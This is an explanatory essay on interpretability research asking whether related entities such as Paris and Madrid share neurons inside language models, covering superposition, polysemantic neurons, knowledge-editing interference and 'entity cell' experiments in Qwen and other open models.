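# Shared neurons for related entities: can Paris and Madrid be told apart inside a language model?

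## What it would mean for a neuron to stand for Paris

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In learning to do so, it also learns facts. Given the prompt "Paris is in the country of", a good model continues with "France". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, want to know where and in what form a model stores such a fact. They have long hoped to find the answer in single neurons, the smallest units of the network, with one for Paris and another for Madrid. But a neuron often responds to several related things, and researchers disagree about how extensive this sharing is and how much it matters.

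The prompts "Paris is in the country of" and "Madrid is in the country of" each give two of the three parts of a fact. The entity is the thing the fact is about, here Paris or Madrid. The relation, here "is in the country of", links the entity to the attribute. The attribute is the value that completes the fact, France for Paris and Spain for Madrid. One entity has many attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses six for every city: country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The Paris and Madrid prompts share a relation and differ in entity, whereas "People in Paris speak" keeps the entity and changes the relation. Much of the research compares prompts that differ in either the entity or the relation while the other stays fixed.

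### From the prompt to the neuron

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B, the open model that Huang and colleagues studied. Each layer has two parts. An attention block carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

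r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the vector at some position after layer i, a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) the output of the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "France" should come out on top.

The neurons are inside the MLP. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron in general as a single unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out one number. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition for language models, treating an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. The first vector detects a pattern in the residual stream. The model multiplies this vector and the residual stream entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum determines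 the neuron's activation. The model then scales the second vector by that activation and adds it to the residual stream. Both vectors are fixed once training ends, so only the activation changes from one prompt to the next.

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated variant, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, analyse. A gated neuron has two detecting vectors, w_in and w_gate, and one writing vector, w_out. It adds to the residual stream

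Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, and Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate controls whether the neuron acts at all. The other product can have either sign, so the same neuron may add its writing vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. Nor does a neuron have to write what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of one that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. Anyone who claims that a neuron stands for Paris therefore has to say whether they mean the input that switches it on or the vector that it contributes.

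Researchers also have to say which token they measured, because every neuron has a separate activation at each token position. Yona and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both chose the last token of the entity's name. In Llama2-7B that is the fragment "is" at the end of "Paris". Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the last fragment is the first point where the model can have combined the whole name. That makes it a reasonable place to look, though Huang and colleagues concede that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead measured at the last token of the whole prompt, which in the Paris example would be "of", where the model is about to produce the answer. A neuron that matters there may do nothing at the city's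 name, and vice versa.

### Two units that go by the name of neuron

Huang and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 4,096 entries of the residual-stream vector at one position and layer of Llama2-7B. These entries are residual coordinates, not MLP neurons. A layer usually has more MLP neurons than residual coordinates. Shilov and colleagues count 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or 14,336 per layer.

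Each MLP neuron applies a non-linear function to its own input, which encourages concepts to align with individual neurons during training. Residual stream coordinates have no such function, so in principle one could rotate all the axes of the residual stream, and every vector that reads from or writes to it in the same way, without changing the model's answers. Arora and colleagues call a set of axes privileged when the architecture encourages concepts to align with them. MLP activations have privileged axes, but MLP outputs do not, because they share the residual stream's coordinates.

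They tested how much this matters on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". They ranked units by estimated contribution, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values and checked how well the model could still tell the right verb form from the wrong one. They needed about 100 times fewer units with MLP activations than with MLP outputs, and they hypothesize that the privileged axes explain the gap. A better way of estimating contributions also improved the results for MLP outputs, so the factor of 100 depends partly on the method, and grammar may behave differently from geography. Still, the result is reason enough to distinguish the two kinds of unit. If residual coordinates mix up the country of Paris with its language, MLP neurons need not do so, and an MLP neuron that cleanly represents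 Paris would not imply that a residual coordinate does.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Yona and colleagues come closest to measuring whether Paris and Madrid use different neurons. They searched Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for a candidate "entity cell" for each of 200 popular entities, meaning the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to it. The search returned neuron 231 in layer 1 for Paris and neuron 10473 in layer 2 for Madrid, counting layers from 0. But it returned the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and one neuron for both Troy and Helen of Troy. This may be only because the search looked at just the last token of each name, and the two names in each pair end in the same word.

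The map records only the top neuron for each entity, and two cities with different top neurons can still share the next hundred. Yona and colleagues did not count how many neurons respond to both Paris and Madrid, and no primary source appears to report that number. The pair is therefore an illustration, and no direct measurement supports either the claim that the two cities inevitably share their neurons or the claim that they share none.

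*Can one attribute of Paris be separated from its others?* For example, if a researcher alters the model's state so that it places Paris in Japan, does the model still answer that people in Paris speak French? Huang and colleagues built their benchmark around swaps of this kind, setting part of the model's state on a Paris prompt to the value it takes on a Tokyo prompt. The question would arise even in a model that had learned about only one city. Some links between attributes also come mostly from the world rather than the model. For instance, a city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse.

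Whether an experiment can tell a neuron for an entity from a neuron for a relation depends on its prompts. Yona and colleagues point out that earlier work on fact neurons used paraphrases of a single fact. Such prompts hold both the entity and the relation fixed, so a neuron that responds to all of them might track Paris, the country relation, or only the combination. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* re-examined such neurons in BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma models and found that some encoded entity-level concepts, while others had a much less clear role. To isolate neurons for an entity, Yona and colleagues keep the entity and vary the rest of the prompt ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The location of Donald Trump"). To find a neuron for a relation, one instead keeps "is in the country of" and varies the cities.

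A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose each city had its own neuron that retrieved everything the model stores about that city. Paris and Madrid would clearly use different neurons, but the Paris neuron would be useless for changing the country the model assigns to Paris without also changing the language, since switching it off would remove both.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

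Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several distinct concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in large language models. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) reports that work on earlier translation networks found a few neurons that responded to only one concept and others that responded to several. Small closed sets, such as the months of the year, took fewer neurons than open categories, such as nouns.

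Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which concepts count as distinct. A neuron that fires for Paris and for poetry is clearly polysemantic, but one that fires for Paris and Madrid might simply detect European capitals, which is a single concept. In that case, it would be a mistake to expect the neuron to detect a particular city. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that much apparent polysemanticity is of this kind and comes from generalisation across related patterns.

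Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and people often use the two words as if they were interchangeable. It means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. A toy case shows how neurons can be polysemantic without it. Let a network have two neurons, A and B, and two concepts to represent, "capital city" (c) and "French" (f). Training happens to produce

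A = c + f and B = c − f

Paris, which is both a capital and French, gives A = 2 and B = 0. Madrid gives A = 1 and B = 1, and Lyon gives A = 1 and B = −1. Neuron A responds to all three cities and cannot by itself tell Madrid from Lyon. However, (A + B)/2 gives "capital city" and (A − B)/2 gives "French", both exactly. Two dimensions are enough for the two concepts, but the concepts' directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Paris and Madrid would therefore seem entangled to someone examining one neuron at a time, even though combinations of the neurons separate them exactly.

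If a third concept, "port", is added to the same two neurons, the three directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the network can at best space them 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is then 1 if it alone is present and −1/2 if only one of the others is present. The network can discard the −1/2 by ignoring negative readings. But if two concepts occur together, each reads 1/2 instead of 1, and rotating the axes does not fix this. The arrangement works well when concepts seldom occur together, and the interference is smaller in a vector with thousands of entries, which has room for enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions. This is the usual reason for expecting related entities to share neurons.

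So a model with superposition must have some polysemantic neurons, but a model can also have them without superposition. In the first toy case, a researcher only needs to find the right subspace (set of directions) to separate the concepts. In the second, there are more concepts than dimensions, so any separation that uses directions alone will leave some interference.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports weight statistics that, interpreted using toy models, suggest the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. Neurons that seem to respond to a single high-level feature, such as whether a text is Python code, appear mostly in the middle layers, though the study holds that current methods cannot settle whether any neuron truly has one meaning. These findings are in slight tension with those of Yona and colleagues, who found 99% of their candidate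 entity cells in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, where superposition should be greatest. The studies used different models, and a layer with heavy superposition may still have a separate neuron for each of the most popular names.

### Activation, attribution and intervention

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to judge whether a neuron stands for Paris. For activation evidence, they record how strongly the neuron responds to prompts about Paris and to prompts about other things. For attribution evidence, they compute a score that estimates how much each neuron contributed to a given output, such as the answer "France". For intervention evidence, they change the neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. They can remove or rescale the activation (ablation) or set it to the value it takes on another prompt (an interchange intervention).

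Activation is the cheapest to collect and the weakest, since a neuron can respond to Paris while nothing later in the model uses what it writes. Attribution comes closer to the output. Shilov and colleagues score a neuron as

| h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

where h is its activation and p the probability of the model's top answer. The derivative tells how fast the answer's log probability would change if the activation moved a little, and multiplying by h extends that slope over the whole activation. If the true effect bends along the way, the estimate is off. The absolute value also hides the direction, so a neuron that pushes against "France" can score as high as one that pushes for it.

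Intervention is the most direct of the three, but removing a neuron that matters can have little effect if other neurons make up for its absence. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model choose a word with an initial vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With all six neurons also switched off, the divergence was 4.56. With any one of them off, it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six on. One of the six could produce most of the effect alone, but switching off even that one made almost no difference while the other five were on.

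If a researcher ablates a supposed Paris neuron and sees no change, the neuron may still have something to do with Paris, because other neurons may be compensating for its loss, though this can't be assumed. In a different group of neurons, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

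## The view that related entities share neurons

There are two reasons to expect Paris and Madrid to share neurons. First, both are European capitals, so a neuron that detects cities, capitals or European places should fire for both. Second, a network with too few neurons has to reuse them, even for unrelated entities. A note on distributed representations by the AI company Anthropic treats these as two different dimensions, which it calls composition and superposition.

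### Shared properties and crowding

The closest thing to a measurement of the first cause comes from computer code. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons that carry different Python constructs, across 14,196 pairs. Constructs of the same kind, such as two exceptions or two warnings, tended to share neurons, but having the same grammatical role mostly made no difference. Among pairs of different kinds, the overlap was highest between a statement and the built-in function that does the same job, such as Python's two ways of deleting something. Nobody has shown that entities behave like code. If they do, Paris and Madrid share neurons because they have properties in common, and a researcher should be able to name the property behind each shared neuron.

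The argument for sharing is that a model has too few neurons for every entity to have its own. Llama-3.1-8B has fewer than half a million MLP neurons, while English Wikipedia alone has articles on several million things.

Counting alone can't show which entities have to share neurons, though. In a 2022 toy model from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it could store more of them, with some interference. Importance and rarity both matter, and Paris is important, so it should be among the last entities that have to share neurons in a crowded network.

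Crowding alone doesn't predict that Paris will share neurons with Madrid in particular. Interference does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, and texts that mention Paris often mention Madrid, so Paris should share its neurons with something unrelated. Neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B may be an example of sharing between unrelated features, since Liu and colleagues found that the texts that activate it fall into several well-separated clusters of meaning.

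Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a reason why related features might end up together after all. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the network reconstructed word i as

ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j + b_i )

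where f_i is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, w_i is the word's direction, b_i is a constant, the sum runs over all the other words, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is the interference. For unrelated words it is noise. But a passage with "December" in it is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the two directions overlap, the interference pushes the reconstruction of "Christmas" the right way.

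With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions clustered by meaning, with verbs, proper names and sports in separate groups. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. The autoencoder only records which words occur, so it is much simpler than a model that answers questions about cities. Still, the results suggest that crowding forces directions to overlap and relatedness influences which ones do.

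### A swap between two shared neurons

Sharing makes trouble for experiments even where nothing is crowded. Suppose a model stores a city's country and continent in two neurons,

n1 = c + k and n2 = c − k

where c codes the country (1 for France, 2 for Spain, 3 for Japan) and k the continent (1 for Europe, −1 for Asia). Later layers recover the country as (n1 + n2)/2 and the continent as (n1 − n2)/2. A researcher who wants the model to place Paris in Japan, but still in Europe, tries an interchange intervention with Tokyo.

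| State | n1 | n2 | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0 | France | Europe |
| Tokyo | 2 | 4 | Japan | Asia |
| Paris with Tokyo's n1 | 2 | 0 | France | Europe |
| Paris with Tokyo's n2 | 2 | 4 | Japan | Asia |
| Paris with Tokyo's c only | 4 | 2 | Japan | Europe |

Swapping n1 changes nothing, because the two cities have the same value there. The researcher might conclude that n1 has no part in either attribute, although it carries half of each. Swapping n2 changes both attributes, which makes country and continent look inseparable, and swapping both neurons produces Tokyo. Swapping whole neurons therefore cannot give Japan in Europe. Setting c alone does, by moving both neurons up by 2 to (4, 2), a state that neither city's prompt would produce.

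Madrid's state is (3, 1), and putting its n1 into Paris gives (3, 0), which decodes to a country of 1.5 and a continent of 1.5, both meaningless values. Swapping a single neuron can thus fail silently, change too much, or leave the model in a state that corresponds to no city, depending only on which two cities the researcher picked.

The directions for c and k in this example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. Methods that search for directions, such as distributed alignment search, are meant for this case.

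### Sparse probes and pairs of names

The first clear evidence of neurons shared by many features in language models dates from 2023, when *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the text has some feature. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so varying k shows how many neurons it takes to detect a feature.

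One set of probes looked for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different separately. Many single neurons distinguished the compound from its parts almost perfectly. But in a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired for a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations alone would not have shown most of this variety.

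Even so, the model can recognise the phrase. The study found three neurons in one layer that all fire for "social security", though each also fires for many other things. Their other triggers differ, so adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This works because only one phrase can end at a given token, so the interfering phrases are never all present at once. A name that spans several tokens, such as Barack Obama, poses the same problem as a compound word.

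A small hand-built network shows the full mechanism by recognising valid pairs of first and last names for eight famous athletes. The designer assigns four athletes to each of its six neurons, so that each athlete has three neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes, adds 1 if the last name does, and subtracts 1, with negative totals set to zero. The network outputs "famous" if the total over all the neurons exceeds 2.5. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, which is enough. "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two neurons that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share, and "Babe Jordan" activates none, so the network rejects both.

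No neuron in this network represents a single athlete. Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning share two of their three neurons, yet the network always distinguishes them. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 12 would be enough for 64 people. *Computation in Superposition* (2024) generalises the idea. Checking every pair of m yes-or-no inputs to see whether both are on takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons if each pair has its own. If few inputs are on at a time, a network can use far fewer neurons, each detecting whether at least two inputs in some subset are on.

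Training does not reliably produce this design. When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the athlete task, a couple of its neurons counted in favor of valid pairs, as in the hand-built version. Others used a different method, in which each first name gets a score and the matching last name gets its negative. A valid pair sums to zero, and any other pair leaves a remainder that counts against it. Two neurons can check any number of pairs this way, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. But neither neuron activates for a valid pair, so they don't record which athlete it was. A language model that also has to say which sport the person plays could not rely on this method alone.

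*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* also casts some doubt on an earlier demonstration, in which a trained network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The gain vanished when an unintended mixing of the inputs was removed from the training targets. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer factual recall in real models neuron by neuron, and mostly failed. So crowded neurons exist, but it is much less clear how much models rely on them to look up facts.

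### Interference between edited facts

Crowding should have a cost, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived it for knowledge editing, the practice of altering a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one fact. They treat the matrix W that turns an MLP's neuron activations into its output as a linear associative memory. Each fact has a key k, the activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of the entity's name, and a value v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Suppose an editor wants the key k_e to yield a new value v_e and wants to disturb everything else as little as possible. Least squares gives the change to make to W:

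W_new = W + (v_e − W k_e) (C⁻¹ k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the model's existing keys. Multiplying W_new by k_e gives exactly v_e, as intended. Multiplying it by the key k_j of some other fact gives the old value plus an interference term:

Δ_j = p(k_e, k_j) (v_e − W k_e), where p(k_e, k_j) = (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

Every further edit adds a term of the same form. The factor v_e − W k_e is nonzero whenever there is something to edit, so the interference is zero only if p is zero. The numerator of p is the dot product of the two keys after whitening, a transformation that gives the keys equal spread in every direction. If the whitened keys for Paris and Madrid are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, and an editor can change the model to place Paris in Italy without changing Madrid's value. If p is 0.3, Madrid's value shifts by 30% of the change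 made to Paris's.

Hu and colleagues computed p for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had pairs with p well away from zero. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and within a model family, the values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. When they edited GPT-J repeatedly, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them.

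The pairs in the tail are the ones relevant to related entities. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and Hu and colleagues conclude that an edit that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other. They attribute such high values to closely related knowledge. I think similar names are a more likely explanation than related meaning, because the two names in every pair at 1.00 end alike.

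Mayakovsky and Bukovsky share "ovsky", and the list also pairs Pierre Trabaud with Patrick Rambaud and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. The next highest value after 1.00 is 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. The input to GPT-J's first MLP depends only on the token at its own position, so names with the same last token would have identical keys whatever they referred to. Paris and Madrid have different last tokens, and these figures don't show that their keys overlap.

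A key is also a whole vector of activations, so p measures overlap between patterns, not between sets of neurons. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular although they use the same two neurons. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues find less superposition in early layers than in late ones, while *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which looked at the weights of individual neurons, infers the opposite. The two studies agree better about model size. In the Pythia models, some factual features had their own neuron only when the model was large enough, which fits the finding that p shrinks with scale. Evidence from small models may therefore overstate the amount of superposition in large ones.

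### Entities as sums of their attributes

The most thorough theoretical case for sharing is Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Earlier theory mostly gave each entity a fixed random vector and left the MLP or attention weights to store every fact about it, so those weights had to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues let training shape the entity vectors as well. An entity's vector can then be a sum of its attributes, so that Paris is roughly

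(country: France) + (language: French) + (continent: Europe)

and the MLP only has to pick out the part that the relation asks for. For N entities and R relations, they prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows only with R log N. The facts have not become free. The total number of parameters stays about the same, because the table of entity vectors now holds what the other weights held before.

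They then checked whether training finds such a solution, using 4,096 entities and randomly drawn facts. With 16 relations, perfect recall took 128 dimensions when the entity vectors were trainable and 512 when they were random and frozen. In a second experiment, they froze the trained MLP, invented a new set of facts, and computed new entity vectors to encode them. The MLP answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts, so its neurons cannot have been storing facts about particular entities. In a model built like this, Paris and Madrid would use the same MLP neurons because every entity does.

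When the researchers made the vectors too small, between 78% and 84% of the mistakes gave the right entity's value for the wrong relation, as if the model had answered "French" when asked for the country of Paris. The model confused one entity with another much less often. This suggests that a model with too little room first loses the distinction between a single entity's attributes. But the experiment's random facts left out the similarities that might make Paris and Madrid easy to confuse, since no two entities could share a value for the same relation. Real cities do share values, and if their vectors are sums of attributes, those of Paris and Madrid would both contain the one for Europe.

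For pretrained models, the support is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict an attribute from the model's state at the last token of an entity's name. On a public set of facts from Wikipedia, tested on three of the models, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the attributes can be decoded from that state, but not that the models decode them the same way.

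### Shared neurons and separate identities

Someone who thinks entities are separable can accept nearly all of this. If a shared neuron detects European capitals, other neurons may still identify Paris and Madrid, perhaps even one for each city, like the candidates that Yona and colleagues found.

A model may also distinguish related entities by the combination of neurons they activate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. Each would also fire for thousands of other people. Similarly, a neuron for capitals and a neuron for France would both fire for many things, but Paris would be the only city to activate both, while Madrid would activate only the first. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports something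 similar for Qwen3.8-27B. In the layer it mapped, few neurons detect a single thing, and most contribute to kinds of context, topics and languages alike. The set of active neurons distinguishes a kind of context from a topic.

This reply works well against the first cause of sharing and less well against the second. If Paris and Madrid overlap because both are capitals, a researcher can leave the shared neuron alone and change the others. If they overlap because the model has too few neurons to represent them separately, a change to Paris may leak into Madrid by the amount that Hu and colleagues' formula gives, and the cities' meanings would not help predict the leak. Telling the causes apart requires checking what else a shared neuron fires for. The comparison needs to include other capitals, because a neuron for capitals looks just like a Paris neuron if the only alternatives are random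 words.

The reply also leaves open how the activations for the two cities differ. A model that answers "France" for one and "Spain" for the other must have some difference in its activations, but the same neurons could be active for both. In the codes used above, Paris and Lyon are both (2, 0) because they share a country and continent, while Madrid is (3, 1). Madrid differs from Paris in how strongly the two neurons fire, and neither neuron is specific to any of the three cities.

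## The view that an entity can have its own neuron

Long before language models existed, neuroscientists debated whether a single brain cell could represent a single thing. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical cell that responds to your grandmother, however she appears, and to nothing else. In 2005 a team led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported something close to one. They recorded from single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other famous people. But when they tested it again later, it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga and three co-authors argued in 2008 that these cells, now called concept cells, are sparse, meaning that each responds to only a small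 share of things, but are not grandmother cells. Patients can look at only so many pictures, so a cell that seems to respond to one person may also respond to people whose pictures were not shown.

That limit is much less severe in a language model, where researchers can record every neuron on any prompt. Yona and colleagues applied the grandmother-cell hypothesis to language models, and the entity cells they report are the best evidence that Paris and Madrid might each have their own neuron.

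### Finding a candidate cell

Their prompts have the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", with attributes ranging from "origin" and "location" to "profit" and "market share". Many of these make little sense for a city, but that doesn't matter because the attributes only need to vary while the entity stays fixed.

Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so Yona and colleagues first put them all on one scale:

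z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A neuron with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 that reaches 1.2 on a Paris prompt has a z of 10. They then computed a stability score over all the prompts about one entity,

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

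and took the neuron with the highest S in the whole model as the candidate cell. The scores of four invented neurons on four Paris prompts show how this works.

| Neuron | z on the four prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 141 |
| B | 20, 4, 14, 2 | 10 | 7.35 | 14 |
| C | 3, 3.1, 2.9, 3 | 3 | 0.07 | 127 |
| D | −10, −11, −9, −10 | −10 | 0.71 | 141 |

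Neurons A and B respond equally strongly on average, but B's score is a tenth of A's because its response depends on the attribute. C responds weakly but very steadily, so its score almost matches A's. D's activation drops far below normal whenever Paris comes up, and its score equals A's because squaring the mean removes the sign.

The score is unreliable when there are few prompts. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes but say they used two prompts per entity to find the neurons, and they acknowledge that this can make individual results unstable. With two prompts, a neuron with z-values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, while one with 10 and 11 scores about 220. Among roughly half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance.

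The formula also doesn't compare Paris with Madrid. Its baseline comes from the final tokens of generic sentence fragments, so a neuron that fires for every city, or for every name, could have a high z on Paris prompts. The results make this less of a worry. A neuron for names in general would rank first for many entities, but the search returned 197 different neurons for 200 entities.

The entities come from PopQA, a set of questions about things that have Wikidata entries. Yona and colleagues started with countries, cities and famous people, then added the most popular of the rest, for a total of 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly film and series titles. They ran the search in seven models from five families, and the results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. Only two candidates in that model were outside the first six layers, the ones for "Power" in layer 22 and "Saw"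 in layer 27, which are both everyday words as well as titles.

### Switching a cell off and on

To test whether the candidate cells matter to the model's answers, Yona and colleagues suppressed each one, multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how much probability the model still gave to correct answers, on a scale where 1 means unimpaired and 0 means the model does no better than with an unfamiliar name. With the Obama cell (neuron 10941 in layer 2) at a factor of −3, the score for Obama fell to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed the test, which required a substantial loss for the target entity without a general breakdown of the model.

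Multiplying the neuron's output by −3 does more than remove its contribution. If the neuron normally adds one unit of its writing vector to the residual stream, a factor of 0 subtracts that unit and a factor of −3 subtracts four. This can reveal a neuron's effect even when other neurons would compensate for its removal. However, it shows only that the model's recall of facts about Obama is sensitive to the direction in which the neuron writes. The model might still have recalled those facts with the neuron removed.

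The other 69 candidates failed this severe test, though they were the neurons that responded most consistently to their entities. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on a different task, looking up network records in the prompt. Ranking neurons by correlation and by ablation picked out the same neuron in only one of five models.

For the converse test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the X, they set the activations in the cell's layer to their average over entities, so that the model would treat X as some unspecified entity, and then increased the activation of that single cell. They counted the model as correct if the first token of a right answer was among its top five predictions.

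The model was asked 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the ablation test, and it answered 109 correctly when given the entity's real name. On those 109 questions, it answered 2 correctly (1.8%) when the name was replaced with an average entity, and the same number when a neuron belonging to a different entity was added. Adding the right entity's neuron instead raised this to 69 (63.3%). Using several neurons rather than one increased the number of entities helped from 41 to 42 of 79.

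They also tried nine strengths for the neuron, from 1 to 200, and reported the best one for each entity. At strength 1, the neuron has the activation it would have if the name were there. At 200, its distance from the average is 200 times as large. They concede that choosing the best strength makes the result optimistic, but this can't explain the whole gap, because nine independent chances at 1.8% would give a success rate of about 15%. The more serious problem is that a neuron at 100 times its normal strength puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The injection shows what the neuron can make the model do, which may differ from what the neuron does when the model reads "Barack Obama".

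If these cells work as Yona and colleagues suggest, each gives access to all the information the model has about an entity, and none stands for a particular fact. To change only the name of Obama's spouse, the researchers trained a perturbation of the whole vector at the same layer instead of using the cell. They added a penalty for disturbing six other facts, such as his birthplace and his vice president, and tried the method only on this one case.

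### Weaker results in other models

Training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions barely changed these neurons. The instruction-tuned version has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons pass the ablation test. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, where 42 entities remained after Yona and colleagues required that the neuron pass the ablation test and that the model answer correctly with the name present. Results were worse in other model families.

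| Model | Cells that passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The second column uses up to five cells per entity and a stricter criterion than the one behind the 63.3% figure. The right answer must reach at least 30% of its probability when the name is present, and must beat both controls by a margin. By this criterion, these small sets of cells work as often in OLMo as in Qwen, but suppressing the target's cell in OLMo also hurt recall about the control entity.

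Yona and colleagues suggest that the composition of Qwen's training data may explain the difference. They also point out that a search for the single best neuron can miss an entity that the model represents with several. The second possibility matters more for Paris and Madrid. If Llama-3.1-8B uses ten neurons for Paris and a different ten for Madrid, the cities are just as distinct as in Qwen, but that search would still mostly fail.

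### What the map shows about Paris and Madrid

The map of top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B includes 11 European capitals: Athens, Berlin, Budapest, Dublin, London, Madrid, Paris, Prague, Rome, Stockholm and Vienna. Each has a different top neuron, and all but Berlin's passed the ablation test. If the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to these cities were one for European capitals, it would appear several times in the list, so the model has something more specific for each city.

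It is less clear what each neuron is specific to. Madrid's top neuron is also the top neuron for Atlético de Madrid, the football club. As with the Japan and Troy pairs, the two names end in the same word, so the neuron may be responding to the word "Madrid", whatever it refers to.

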